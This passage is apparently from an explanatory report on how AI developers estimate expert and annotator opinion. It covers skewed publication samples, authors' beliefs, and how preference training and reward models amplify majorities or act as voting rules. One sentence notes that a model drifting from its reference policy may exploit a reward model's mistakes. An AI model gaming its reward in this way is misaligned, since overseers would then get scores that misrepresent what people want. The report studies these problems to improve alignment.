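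These answers describe what people say they would do, and more than two in five of the participants were students, who seldom referee. Some of the philosophers furthest to the left also complained, describing hostility from liberals, and one reported losing a grant partly for being a feminist. The researchers class concern for animal welfare as a left-leaning view, so a defence of meat-eating might meet some of this resistance. They did not test this, and since about half of philosophers accept eating meat, many on the left must accept it too.

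Authors also differ in how much they write. Basu explains that young philosophers have a career incentive to submit as many papers as possible, because acceptance is slow and unpredictable. A philosopher with a secure post and one carefully considered opinion may publish it only once.

These differences can multiply after publication. A free paper may appear on the author's website, in an archive and on course pages, while a chapter in an expensive book may never enter the training text. Developers usually remove exact copies, but summaries and replies remain, and every reply to a famous paper restates its argument. Bold papers probably benefit most. In *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, Plakias doubts that carefully hedged claims get as much attention as sweeping ones.

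Finally, the developer collects texts from only some languages and archives. A collection of English-language journals omits the Hindi-language ethicist whom the PhilPapers list also missed. Reweighting cannot fix this, because the collection has no text by that author to count more heavily.

### One profession, four answers

The hypothetical profession whose survey split evenly shows how much these filters can change a result. Of its 1,000 philosophers, 600 accept eating meat (view A) and 400 object to it (view B). Suppose 5% of the A-holders write about meat and publish two papers each, while 15% of the B-holders write about it and publish four each.

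| What the developer counts | A | B | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the profession | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Survey respondents | 120 | 120 | 50% |
| Published authors | 30 | 60 | 33% |
| Papers | 60 | 240 | 20% |

In this example, a developer could truthfully report either that experts favour A by three to two or that the expert literature opposes A by four to one. The two results differ even though nobody has lied, changed their mind or miscounted.

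The filters multiply, which is easiest to see with odds, the number for A divided by the number for B:

odds among papers = odds in the profession × ratio of writing rates × ratio of papers per author

The odds here are 1.5 × (5/15) × (2/4) = 0.25, or one paper for A to every four for B. If people also copied or restated B's papers twice as often as A's, the odds would halve again and A's share of the text would fall to 11%.

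The filters' effects multiply, so several weak filters can together produce a strong bias. Five filters that each favour B by 1.25 to 1 would together favour it by about 3 to 1 (1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05), so an evenly divided profession would produce a literature that was about 75% for B.

A developer who sees only the papers cannot infer how many people in the profession hold A. A literature in which 20% of papers favor A could come from this profession, where 60% of people hold A, or from one where 20% do and both sides write equally often. Counting each author once corrects for differences in output and raises A's share from 20% to 33%. To get from 33% to 60%, the developer would have to know how many people on each side never wrote anything, which the papers don't show. These numbers are invented, and in another field most of the people who never write might be on the other side.

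### Whether authors believe what they publish

So far, a paper that argues for A has counted as evidence that its author holds A. Philosophers have debated this assumption since 2019, when Plakias argued that there is nothing wrong with publishing a claim one does not believe. Plakias argued that a rule requiring belief would favour arrogant philosophers over humble ones, because humble philosophers are more likely to doubt their own view when able colleagues reject it.

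Most of this debate is about whether authors should believe what they publish, but a developer needs to know whether they do. The two sides are not far apart on that question. Plakias thinks most authors probably do and denies only that they have to. Buckwalter, who thinks they should, acknowledges that nobody has systematically investigated how widely researchers accept such a rule. The exceptions still matter because they show what a model might learn from a paper whose author has doubts.

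One kind of exception is the researcher who backs a theory without being convinced of it. Fleisher's *Endorsement and Assertion* gives the example of Greger Larson, an evolutionary biologist who wrote with colleagues that genetic and archaeological evidence "reveal" that people domesticated dogs twice. When a journalist asked how confident he was, Larson said that if he was being bold he would put it at seven out of ten.

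Fleisher does not think Larson did anything wrong. On his account, researchers assert things in two roles. In the evidential role, they add to the information others rely on, as when a biologist reports the result of a DNA test, and they need to be in a strong position to know that what they assert is true. In the advocacy role, they propose a theory so that others will challenge it, and commitment to the theory is enough. A single argument can contain both kinds of assertion, and they look alike in print.

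This complicates learning values from ethics papers. When an ethicist describes how farmers confine pigs, the description plays the evidential role, while the conclusion that buying pork is wrong usually plays the advocacy role. A developer wants the moral conclusion, but on Fleisher's account the author need not believe it. Plakias adds that a single sentence can play both roles, since a student may take on trust what a specialist would dispute. The training text doesn't label which role the author intended.

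A second kind of author sincerely holds a view without believing it. Barnett, in *Philosophy Without Belief*, addresses the worry that it is irrational to be confident of a view that many equally able philosophers reject. Barnett proposes that philosophers set that disagreement aside and hold the views to which the arguments alone seem to lead them. Fleisher's *Defense of Endorsement* lists other substitutes for belief that philosophers have proposed, including hypothesising, acceptance and speculation.

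To show that this can be sensible, Barnett imagines a team of five voting on the answer to a yes-or-no logic problem. One member, Vi, is right 90% of the time, and each of the others is right 75% of the time. If everyone defers to Vi, the team is right 90% of the time. If they all vote for the answers they reached on their own, and their errors are independent, the team is right about 93% of the time. A member who disagrees with Vi has only a 25% chance of being right, but the team does better if that member votes for their own answer.

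If philosophers work this way, their papers give a developer better evidence about whether eating meat is wrong, because Condorcet's result depends on people judging independently, but worse evidence about what philosophers believe all things considered. Surveys don't entirely avoid this problem. The PhilPapers Survey asks which view a person accepts or leans toward, and a philosopher could also answer that in the way Barnett describes.

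The third kind of author is more troubling. Sarıhan (2022), in *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don't Believe*, imagines a philosopher who thinks that torturing people for information is wrong, but also thinks that a popular objection to it fails. The philosopher writes an article refuting that objection and considers mentioning better ones, but leaves them out because they would make the article longer and easier to attack. The article appears as "A Defence of Interrogation by Torture" and becomes influential.

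Sarıhan objects when authors withhold specific reasons for doubting what they publish, because those reasons are evidence. The objection does not cover authors who doubt all philosophical claims equally, or who have a vague feeling that something is wrong but cannot say what, because readers would learn nothing about the particular argument from such doubts.

A vegetarian philosopher could publish a rebuttal of one weak argument for vegetarianism. Anyone sorting papers by conclusion would then count the philosopher as a defender of eating meat. The larger problem is that the paper would leave out the philosopher's better arguments for vegetarianism, so a model trained on it couldn't learn from them.

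Buckwalter defends a belief norm that covers a paper's central claims and its evidence rather than every sentence, so the opponent of torture could publish the rebuttal by claiming only that one objection fails. Buckwalter's historical example is the physicist William Henry Bragg, who published articles in 1907 and 1908 suggesting that X-rays might be made of matter. In private, Bragg thought this was merely the best model available and that he had "no right to claim more", and he hedged accordingly in at least some of his articles. If all authors did this, a careful reader could infer their beliefs from their papers.

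Plakias says hedging might not work, because hedged papers may be harder to publish and because some authors distrust their own judgment so thoroughly that they can't say how much to hedge. Plakias imagines Rayna, who publishes a dissertation chapter at her adviser's suggestion and keeps defending it because her job depends on it, though she has little confidence in its argument, which happens to be correct.

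Whether journals require authors to believe what they publish would affect what a model reads. The literature would overrepresent confident people if journals required belief, but without that rule some of it will come from people like Rayna. Basu favours requiring belief, or at least some form of commitment, because career pressure already tempts authors to publish whatever a journal will take.

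Even authors who believe what their papers argue may have become convinced only while arguing it. Plakias cites research on advocacy bias, the tendency of people who must defend a position to become more convinced of it and worse at spotting its flaws. A philosopher who set out to test an argument against eating meat might become a vegetarian in the course of publishing it. Her survey answers would then agree with her papers, but the two would not be independent sources.

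A paper is therefore good evidence that someone thought an argument worth making, but weaker evidence of what that person values. This may make only a modest difference to a rough count of opinion. Suppose that in the example a tenth of the papers on each side came from authors who held the opposite view. People who hold A would then have written 78 of the 300 papers, or 26% instead of 20%. That change is small compared with the fall from 60% to 20% that occurred because the two sides write at different rates.

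### What experts think their colleagues think

Researchers in two fields have measured how accurately experts guess their colleagues' opinions. These guesses draw on what experts read, but also on conversations, conferences and gossip, so they are only indirect evidence of the view that is visible in public.

Alongside the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, Bourget and Chalmers ran a metasurvey in which 216 philosophers from the same 99 departments guessed how their colleagues had answered. Their worst collective guess was about aesthetic value. *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* reports that they expected a split of 68% subjective to 32% objective, while the survey found 45% subjective and 54% objective.

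They wrote in their first note that the average guess was off by 20 points or more on many questions. *What do philosophers believe?* gives the full results, which show only two errors of that size and five more between 17 and 20 points. On five of the thirty questions, the average guess was within 1.2 points of the actual figure. Individual guesses were less accurate than these averages suggest. They were typically off by about 15 points, which on a two-sided question is the difference between an even split and 65 to 35.

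The second-largest error concerned the distinction between statements that are true by meaning alone, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements whose truth depends on how the world is. This distinction divided G. A. Cohen's Oxford and Harvard students. Philosophers expected an even split, but 71% of those who took a side accepted the distinction. W. V. Quine's 1951 attack on it is one of the most famous papers of the twentieth century, and philosophers may have mistaken the paper's fame for agreement with it.

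Something similar may explain why philosophers overestimated how many of their colleagues accept scepticism, the view that nobody can know whether there is an external world. They guessed 13.6%, but the survey found 5.3%. Scepticism is a staple of philosophy teaching and writing. One of Sarıhan's invented authors publishes an argument against the existence of a mind-independent world while still assuming that the argument must be flawed. A model that estimated scepticism's popularity from the number of pages about it would probably make the same error as the philosophers, on a larger scale.

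On average, philosophers underestimated support for their own views by 2.5 points, so wishful thinking does not explain the errors. They seem more likely to have shared a misleading picture of the field.

Such a picture can also affect what people write next. Bourget and Chalmers suggest that the received wisdom in a field may rest on what people think most people think. They imagine a philosopher who accepts the distinction about meaning but leaves it out of an article it would strengthen, because she wrongly believes that most of her colleagues reject it. The published record, which later readers and models learn from, then contains one fewer article relying on a view that most of the profession holds.

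The second study concerns natural language processing (NLP), the field that developed language models. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers for their own opinions and their guesses about their colleagues' opinions. One statement was that scaling up existing techniques, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Respondents guessed that 47% of researchers would agree, but only 17% did. The survey took place several months before ChatGPT appeared, so it is a poor guide to what these researchers think now, but it still shows that researchers can badly misjudge what others in their field believe.

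Unlike the philosophers, the people in this group were all active authors. Michael and colleagues restricted their results to people who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, so the gap can't come from a difference between people who publish and people who don't. Enthusiasts for scale may have written more, or attracted more attention. Michael and colleagues mention the second possibility when they list "amplification of already-prominent or controversial voices" among the biases in how researchers learn about their field.

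Two other answers suggest that public debate can underrepresent or overrepresent dissatisfied people. About 67% of respondents agreed that most NLP research is of dubious scientific value, 19 points more than they had guessed, and Michael and colleagues suggest that critics of the field's standards may not often say so in public. On restricting the circulation of papers under anonymous review, 63% were in favor, but respondents had guessed about 51%, and opponents had been vocal on Twitter.

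The survey figures may also be skewed. The 327 respondents were about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified, and 37% had heard about the survey through Twitter. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main association. Even so, nonresponse would have to be extreme to turn 17% into 47%.

### Papers and people in climate science

In climate science, researchers have counted both papers and people. *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*, by John Cook and colleagues (2013), sorted 11,944 abstracts by whether they accepted that humans are causing global warming. Of these, 32.6% endorsed the claim, 0.7% rejected it, 0.3% were uncertain and 66.4% took no position. Among the abstracts that took a position, 97.1% endorsed it.

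Someone who counted all of the same abstracts could report that only a third endorse human-caused warming. That would be misleading if the other authors saw no need to say so, as with the paper on tipping. There is some evidence for this. When Cook and colleagues asked authors to rate their own papers, a smaller share were rated as taking no position than when the abstracts were rated.

A year later, Bart Verheggen and colleagues published *Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming*, a survey of 1,868 scientists who study aspects of climate change. Scientists with more expertise were more likely to agree that greenhouse gases from human activity were the dominant driver of recent warming. About half of the respondents had published more than ten peer-reviewed papers on the subject, and 90% of that group explicitly agreed.

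The 97% and 90% counts agree rather well once we allow for differences in question and sample, so the gap between them shouldn't be read as the gap between papers and people. Verheggen's respondents had to accept a more specific claim, that greenhouse gases are the dominant driver. The survey also deliberately included dissenters. According to *Climate Science Survey Questions and Responses* (2015), a background report from PBL, the Dutch environmental agency that ran the survey, the researchers added about 200 people who had signed public statements against mainstream climate science. These people made up almost 5% of the respondents, and about half of them had published on climate change only outside peer-reviewed journals.

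The survey also gives a real example of unequal output. PBL's *Qualitative assessment of the contribution of greenhouse gases to global warming* (2014) divides 1,620 respondents by how many papers they had published:

| Papers published | Respondents |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 388 |
| 4 to 10 | 480 |
| 11 to 30 | 373 |
| 31 to 300 | 379 |

The most prolific group, those with at least 31 papers each, was 23% of these scientists. They would account for 41% of the total, counting a joint paper once for each author, if each had written only 31 papers and everyone else had written the most that their band allows. The true share must be higher, perhaps much higher, because some in the prolific group had written hundreds.

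Since agreement rose with expertise, counting papers instead of people probably makes the consensus look somewhat stronger. That does little harm if the most productive climate scientists also know the evidence best. It is more worrying in food ethics, where an author might write thirty papers against meat out of expertise or conviction, and we couldn't tell which from the papers alone.

News coverage tilted the other way. *Scientists' views about attribution of global warming* (2014) found that the scientists who thought human influence on the climate was insignificant reported the most frequent media coverage of their views. The researchers' *FAQ for the article “Scientists’ Views about Attribution of Global Warming”* describes this as a skewed picture of scientific opinion. A language model learns from both newspapers and journals, so whether it overstates or understates a consensus may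 depend on how much of each the developer collected.

A direct test in philosophy would compare each person's answer to a survey question with the conclusions of their own papers on it. Neither the PhilPapers Survey nor the metasurvey did this. On the question of eating meat, such a study could show how often authors argue for something they don't accept, and whether the most prolific authors hold unusual views. Most philosophers have never written about meat, so the researchers would also need survey answers from them to learn how their views differ from the authors' views.

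### What texts contain that surveys leave out

Papers are still the better source for some purposes, because they give people room to explain their views. A survey asks people to choose between a few short answers, and many philosophers decline to. In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, 37.2% of respondents chose neither empiricism nor rationalism, a larger share than chose either position. That figure includes the 11.4% of respondents who held an intermediate view, the 6.3% who accepted both and the 9.8% who found the question too unclear to answer. On politics, 41.0% chose none of the three positions offered.

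Whole subjects can drop out of a survey for the same reason. For their 2009 survey, Bourget and Chalmers wanted to include questions about the history of philosophy and the philosophy of gender and race, but had difficulty finding any that worked in the format. A collection of texts can cover these subjects, along with the non-analytic traditions that the survey neglected, if the developer gathers texts on them.

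Texts also show where people who give the same survey answer would disagree. A survey might record the same answer from three philosophers who think eating meat is wrong for different reasons. One objects to the suffering of animals on farms, another thinks that killing an animal wrongs it however well it lived, and the third worries about the climate. The first would accept beef from a cow that had a good life and a painless death, but the second would not. The third might object to that beef as much as any other, but accept eating a backyard hen.

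The strongest argument for using texts in a value-learning system may be that they give reasons, which the system can apply to cases no survey covered. If a user asks about meat grown from cells in a factory, knowing what share of philosophers accept eating meat hardly helps. The reasons in the literature help much more, since an objection based on suffering disappears if no animal suffers, while an objection based on energy use might remain. A paper with a bad argument can be useful too, because other authors have usually explained what is wrong with it.

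This argument holds even if some authors don't believe their conclusions. Rayna's argument is just as good whether or not she has confidence in it, and a model can learn from a vegetarian's well-made case for eating meat. Belief matters when the developer treats papers as votes. A developer could take the reasons from the literature and the shares of opinion from a survey, but would have to keep the two separate. Ordinary pretraining doesn't do this, because the model learns from how often a conclusion appears as well as from the arguments for it.

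## What training does with a divided sample

In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce opinions in roughly the proportions in which they appear in its training text. Preference training instead pushes the model towards whichever answers score highest, so the model can end up almost always giving an answer that only a modest majority of annotators preferred.

Suppose a developer has decided whose views should count and has found 100 annotators who represent those people perfectly. When shown two answers to the question about eating meat, 60 prefer "it is permissible" and 40 prefer "it is wrong". With common training settings, the finished model will give the first answer about 98% of the time.

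### From 60% to 98%

Training first turns the annotators' choices into scores. Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each answer y has a score r(y), and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as A's lead grows. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices most probable. When 60% choose A, the best fit is:

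r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.405

At this stage, anyone who knows the gap can still calculate the 60–40 split from it. But the reward model produces the same gap whether 60 people firmly prefer A and 40 firmly prefer B, or all 100 slightly prefer A and often misjudge, so the gap can't be used to distinguish a divided population from a noisy one.

Next, the developer adjusts the language model to earn higher scores. The model's policy, written π, is the set of probabilities with which it gives each answer, so π(A) is the probability that it gives A. The reference policy, π_ref, is the policy it had before this step. The developer looks for the policy that maximises:

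average score − β × KL(π, π_ref)

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy is from the reference policy. It is the average of ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over the answers the new policy gives, and is zero if the policies are identical. The positive number β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Developers include this penalty because, as Liu and colleagues explain, a model that drifts too far may exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of improving.

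At the best policy, moving a little more probability from B to A would gain exactly as much in score as it would cost in penalty. For two answers, this means:

r(A) − r(B) = β × [ln(π(A) / π(B)) − ln(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B))]

Putting in the score gap and rearranging gives the odds of A against B:

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

If the reference policy is even between the two answers, the first factor is 1. With β = 0.1, the odds are then 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, which is where the 98% comes from. With β = 1, they are 1.5 to 1, and the 60–40 split survives. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive this rule, show that it also holds for direct preference optimisation, and report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. From an even reference policy, the rule gives these results:

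| Annotators who prefer A | Model gives A at β = 1 | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

The choice of annotators therefore matters far more than the surveys suggest. In the PhilPapers Survey, 40.6% of applied ethicists who took a side accepted eating meat, compared with 55.1% of other philosophers. If the annotators in each group chose the answer they agreed with, a model trained on the applied ethicists at β = 0.1 would call eating meat permissible about 2% of the time, and one trained on the other philosophers about 89% of the time. Nonresponse alone could have moved the survey's figures by several points, so a developer who relied on the survey could end up with a model that usually calls eating meat permissible or one that usually calls it impermissible.

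The result also depends on the reference policy. In the hypothetical profession whose papers opposed eating meat by four to one, 60% of the members accepted it. If pretraining on those papers gave the model odds of one to four, comparisons from the members themselves would bring A to about 94% at β = 0.1 but only 27% at β = 1, neither of which is close to 60%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which the reference policy hardly ever gives one of the answers and training cannot bring it back. The paper calls this preference collapse and reports it in experiments on two fairly small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B. Dropping the penalty altogether does not help minorities either. As *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes, the best policy is then to give the top-scoring answer every time, however narrow its lead.

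These percentages describe the policy that training is meant to produce, which actual training may not reach. Annotators may also be shown a third answer that presents both views, and may prefer it to the other two.

Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that sharpening towards the majority can help when disagreement is mostly error. If 95% of annotators prefer the correct dose of a medicine and 5% pick the wrong one, a model that preserved the split would give one patient in twenty the wrong dose. Much of the 37% disagreement in Anthropic's 2022 data may be error. But β applies to every question, so a setting that removes mistakes about medicine also removes the minority view about meat.

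Their remedy splits the KL penalty into two parts. One part, with weight α, rewards the policy for spreading its probability over different answers. The other, with weight β, discourages answers that the reference policy rarely gives. The odds become:

π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)]^(β/α) × (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/α)

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, even the model that started at one to four ends up giving A about 57% of the time. But in tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, Slocum and colleagues found that answers got worse as α rose, and that a value between the usual setting and full proportionality worked best. Proportional answers are also an odd way to represent a divided group, since six users in ten would hear that eating meat is permissible and the other four would hear that it is wrong.

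### A reward model as a voting rule

With more than two answers, an answer can lose even if most annotators prefer it to each of the others. Suppose B is now the view that eating meat is permissible only if the animal lived well, and C is the view that it is always wrong. If 60 annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, then A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and an election that compared the answers in pairs would choose A.

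The Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. It chooses B:

| Annotators | Points for A | Points for B | Points for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 who rank A, B, C | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 who rank B, C, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | 120 | 140 | 40 |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a standard reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count if it has unlimited data and annotators compare every pair equally often. This is because the model gives each answer a single score, which has to summarise how the answer does against all its rivals. B loses narrowly to A but always beats C, so its average win rate is the highest.

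Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to this example gives B a reward about 0.305 higher than A's. The reward model therefore predicts that only 42% of annotators prefer A to B, although 60% do. At β = 0.1, with a reference policy that is equally likely to produce A or B, the language model would produce B about 95% of the time.

B is arguably a good result, since every annotator ranks it first or second and 40% rank A last. But the developer never chose to favour compromise over majority rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists this among several cases in machine learning where a training objective works as a voting rule that nobody openly adopted.

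The Borda count also rewards strategic answers. If the 60 supporters of A falsely ranked B last, A would keep its 120 points, B would fall to 80 and C would rise to 100, so A would win. Annotators can do this without knowing any theory, by marking down the main rival whenever it appears. Crowdworkers paid by the task may have little reason to do so, but activists who volunteered to train a model on animal ethics might have one.

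Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose including the information lowers satisfaction by one point for each of 80 richer students and raises it by ten points for each of 20 poorer students. Total satisfaction rises by 120 points, but 80% of the comparisons favor leaving the information out.

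No way of processing the comparisons could reliably fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons from people with different preferences are not always enough to identify the answer with the highest average value. They also proved that pooling generally does rank answers by average value when disagreement comes from random error that affects every answer alike. Pooled training therefore suits a noisy population much better than a divided one. But weighing the intensity of preferences is also risky, because it gives extra influence to whoever holds the most extreme ones.

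### Duplicates and acceptable losers

Each answer's score depends on which other answers it is compared with, so the choice of answers can decide the winner. In the example above, leaving C out would make A win by 60 to 40. Adding near-copies of A can have the same effect, even if no annotator's preferences change. Suppose three more wordings of A are added. Each of the four wordings beats B 60% of the time, C 60% of the time and the other wordings half the time, for an average of 54%. B beats each wording of A 40% of the time and C always, for an average of 52%, so A now comes first.

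When annotators vote for a single favourite, near-identical answers split the vote, as in the earlier example with the PhilPapers figures. In paired comparisons, adding near-copies of answer A helps A against answer B, because B usually loses to each copy too.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, proved that standard reward training is vulnerable to near-duplicate answers and tested the effect on answers to the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote the descriptions and also played three types of annotator, who gave different weight to food, art and romance. Descriptions about romance had the highest average score in the original data, but descriptions about art had the highest after the researchers added near-duplicates.

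Their solution weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other answer in the pool. Near-copies then share roughly the weight one of them would have alone. In the Paris test, this kept the scores roughly stable.

The method needs a measure of similarity, and a poor one could hide real disagreement. "Eating meat is fine" and "eating meat is fine if the animal lived well" share most of their words, but a cattle farmer who keeps animals indoors would not call them copies. The test also used a single prompt and simulated people, so it shows that duplicates can change the outcome but not how often they do. There is some reason to expect the problem in practice, because language models usually write the answers that annotators compare. A model trained on four papers against meat for every one in favour may give annotators a similarly lopsided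 set of answers.

Asking for one preferred answer can also hide the fact that people find several acceptable. *Hidden Consensus* tested this with 20 Malaysian participants. The study used a language model to generate prompts on topics from Malaysian online discussions, such as religion, language and work, and collected answers to each prompt from three models. For each of 107 prompts, three participants judged every answer acceptable or unacceptable, giving 321 sets of judgments. Participants could accept as many answers as they liked.

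At least two of the three participants accepted more than one answer on 85 prompts, or 79%. A rule that keeps only the most accepted answer would discard the others and misrepresent how much support each position had. The answers in position A came first on 57 prompts, those in B on 36 and those in C on 14, but a majority accepted them on 79, 80 and 73 prompts. Part of A's lead may come from how the researchers broke ties, since 44 prompts had no single most accepted answer.

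The 79% figure is close to what chance would produce. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 answers they judged, or 65%. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. However, participants who accepted more answers were no less likely to agree with the majority, and participants gave sensible reasons for accepting some of the discarded answers. The study therefore supports the modest conclusion that people often accept several answers when the form lets them. A pairwise form that requires a choice would still record a winner, and training could then turn a slight preference into a near-certainty. The study did not include training a reward model, so it could not measure that effect.

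### Dropping inconsistent annotators

A developer may want to remove careless annotators before training, and some ratings do look meaningless. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harmfulness ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor that meant almost the same thing. Across pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

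However, removing the less consistent annotators also changed the balance of opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. They sorted the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random selections of the same person's ratings. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average.

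They then simulated small projects by repeatedly drawing five annotators for each prompt and taking the majority's verdict on whether it was harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the annotators, instead of from everyone, reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11.

Ghafouri and colleagues treat consistency as a sign of genuine preferences, but their measure may also pick up differences in moral outlook. An annotator who condemns every prompt about animal farming would vary little within that theme, while one who objects to cages but not to pasture would vary a lot, and for good reason. Developers who filtered by this measure could remove people who draw finer distinctions and keep those with more sweeping views.

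Repeating identical questions would avoid that problem, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 annotation budget. Choosing reliable people in advance would be harder, since annotators' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency. Whether either kind of filtering produces better reward models is still unknown.

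### Methods that keep track of the division

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that pooled training largely sidesteps the question of how to combine conflicting preferences. Several other methods address it, but most require the developer to know more about the annotators, and one also requires information about users. The last column assumes the original two answers and an even reference policy:

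| Method | Needed about annotators | Needed about users | Result for the 60–40 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled scores, β = 0.1 | Nothing | Nothing | 98% for the majority's answer |
| Pooled scores with α = 1 | Nothing | Nothing | 60–40 |
| A distribution of scores | Nothing | Nothing | Cannot tell division from noise with only two answers |
| A reward model for each group | Who made each comparison, and the groups or their number | Nothing | Two sets of scores, still to be combined |
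| Maximising the worst-off group's satisfaction | The same | Nothing | About 50–50 |
| Different answers for different groups | Each annotator's groups | Each user's groups | Each group gets the answer it prefers |

#### A distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each answer a range of possible scores instead of a single score. In the three-answer example, A beats B and C equally often even though everyone prefers B to C. No single score for A fits that pattern, but a wide spread does, because 60% of the annotators rate A highly and 40% rate it very low. The method can find this spread without any record of who made which choice.

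They tested it on data from Anthropic's 2022 project, in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They mixed the two sets, hid which was which, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the answers rather than from unrecorded differences in how people judged. One version of the method put this share at 89% for the helpfulness data, 77% for the harmlessness data and 53% for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture showed that the method had detected more than one standard.

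A developer can use the spread of an answer's possible scores to avoid contentious answers. In tests on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25.1% of cases. When the researchers judged answers by the bottom 1% of their score distributions, the figure fell to 13.4%, while accuracy at recognising helpful answers dropped only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

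That is a good trade when the low scores come from people who noticed a danger. But in a moral dispute, judging an answer by the bottom 1% of its scores gives something like a veto to whoever dislikes it most. If the question is whether eating meat is wrong, both "permissible" and "wrong" would score badly, and the model might settle on an answer too vague for anyone to object to. The method also does not show who disagrees or why, since inconsistent annotators can also produce a wide spread of scores.

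#### A reward model for each group

A developer who knows who made each comparison can fit separate scores for groups with different preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested the alternative by training one reward model on two groups with different preferences, both played by GPT-4. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the first group's choices 70.4% of the time and the second's 66.8%. When the second group was ten times as large as the first, accuracy fell to 42% for the first group, which is worse than chance, and rose to 71.6% for the second.

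Their method finds the groups without labels. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with one reward model for each. The software assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its assigned annotators, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. With two simulated groups, it had sorted every annotator correctly after four rounds. Real annotators would probably be harder to sort, because few people follow a written description of their preferences as closely as GPT-4 does.

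Small groups also supply little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) addresses this by using everyone's data to learn which features of answers matter to all groups, then using those features to fit each group's preferences. A small group of vegetarians could benefit from what the model learned about clear writing from everyone else. The method still requires each comparison to be labeled with the group it came from.

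#### Helping the worst-off group

Even when each group has its own scores, developers must still decide how one model should answer everybody. Chakraborty and colleagues adopt an egalitarian rule and choose the policy that makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible, subject to the usual KL penalty. At each training step, the software finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the model in that group's favour.

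In one test, GPT-4 compared the resulting model's answers with the starting model's, judging by each group's preferences. The new model won 57.5% of comparisons for one group and 60.0% for the other. A model trained on pooled data with a ten-to-one majority won 55.1% for the majority but only 45.1% for the minority. The rule made the model win much more often for the minority without visibly hurting the majority, although the test used only 50 prompts and a simulated judge.

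Both groups could gain because their preferences were partly compatible. In another experiment, one group wanted cheerful film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can be both. But "eating meat is permissible" and "eating meat is wrong" are incompatible. If a group's satisfaction is the probability that it gets its preferred answer, the rule gives each answer half the time, even if the groups make up 99% and 1% of the sample. The result then depends heavily on which groups the developer recognises, and not on their size.

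The rule also has to compare satisfaction across groups, which the data do not support. Adding the same number to all of one group's scores doesn't change any prediction about that group's choices, but it can change which group appears worst off. The developer therefore has to set each group's zero point by convention, for example at the group's satisfaction with the original model.

Later work has tried to reduce these drawbacks. *MPO* (2025) notes that max-min training takes a lot of computation because it requires several reward models, and that balancing competing aims makes it unstable. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) compares each output's score with other scores from the same preference group, so that a large group's scores do not outweigh a small group's.

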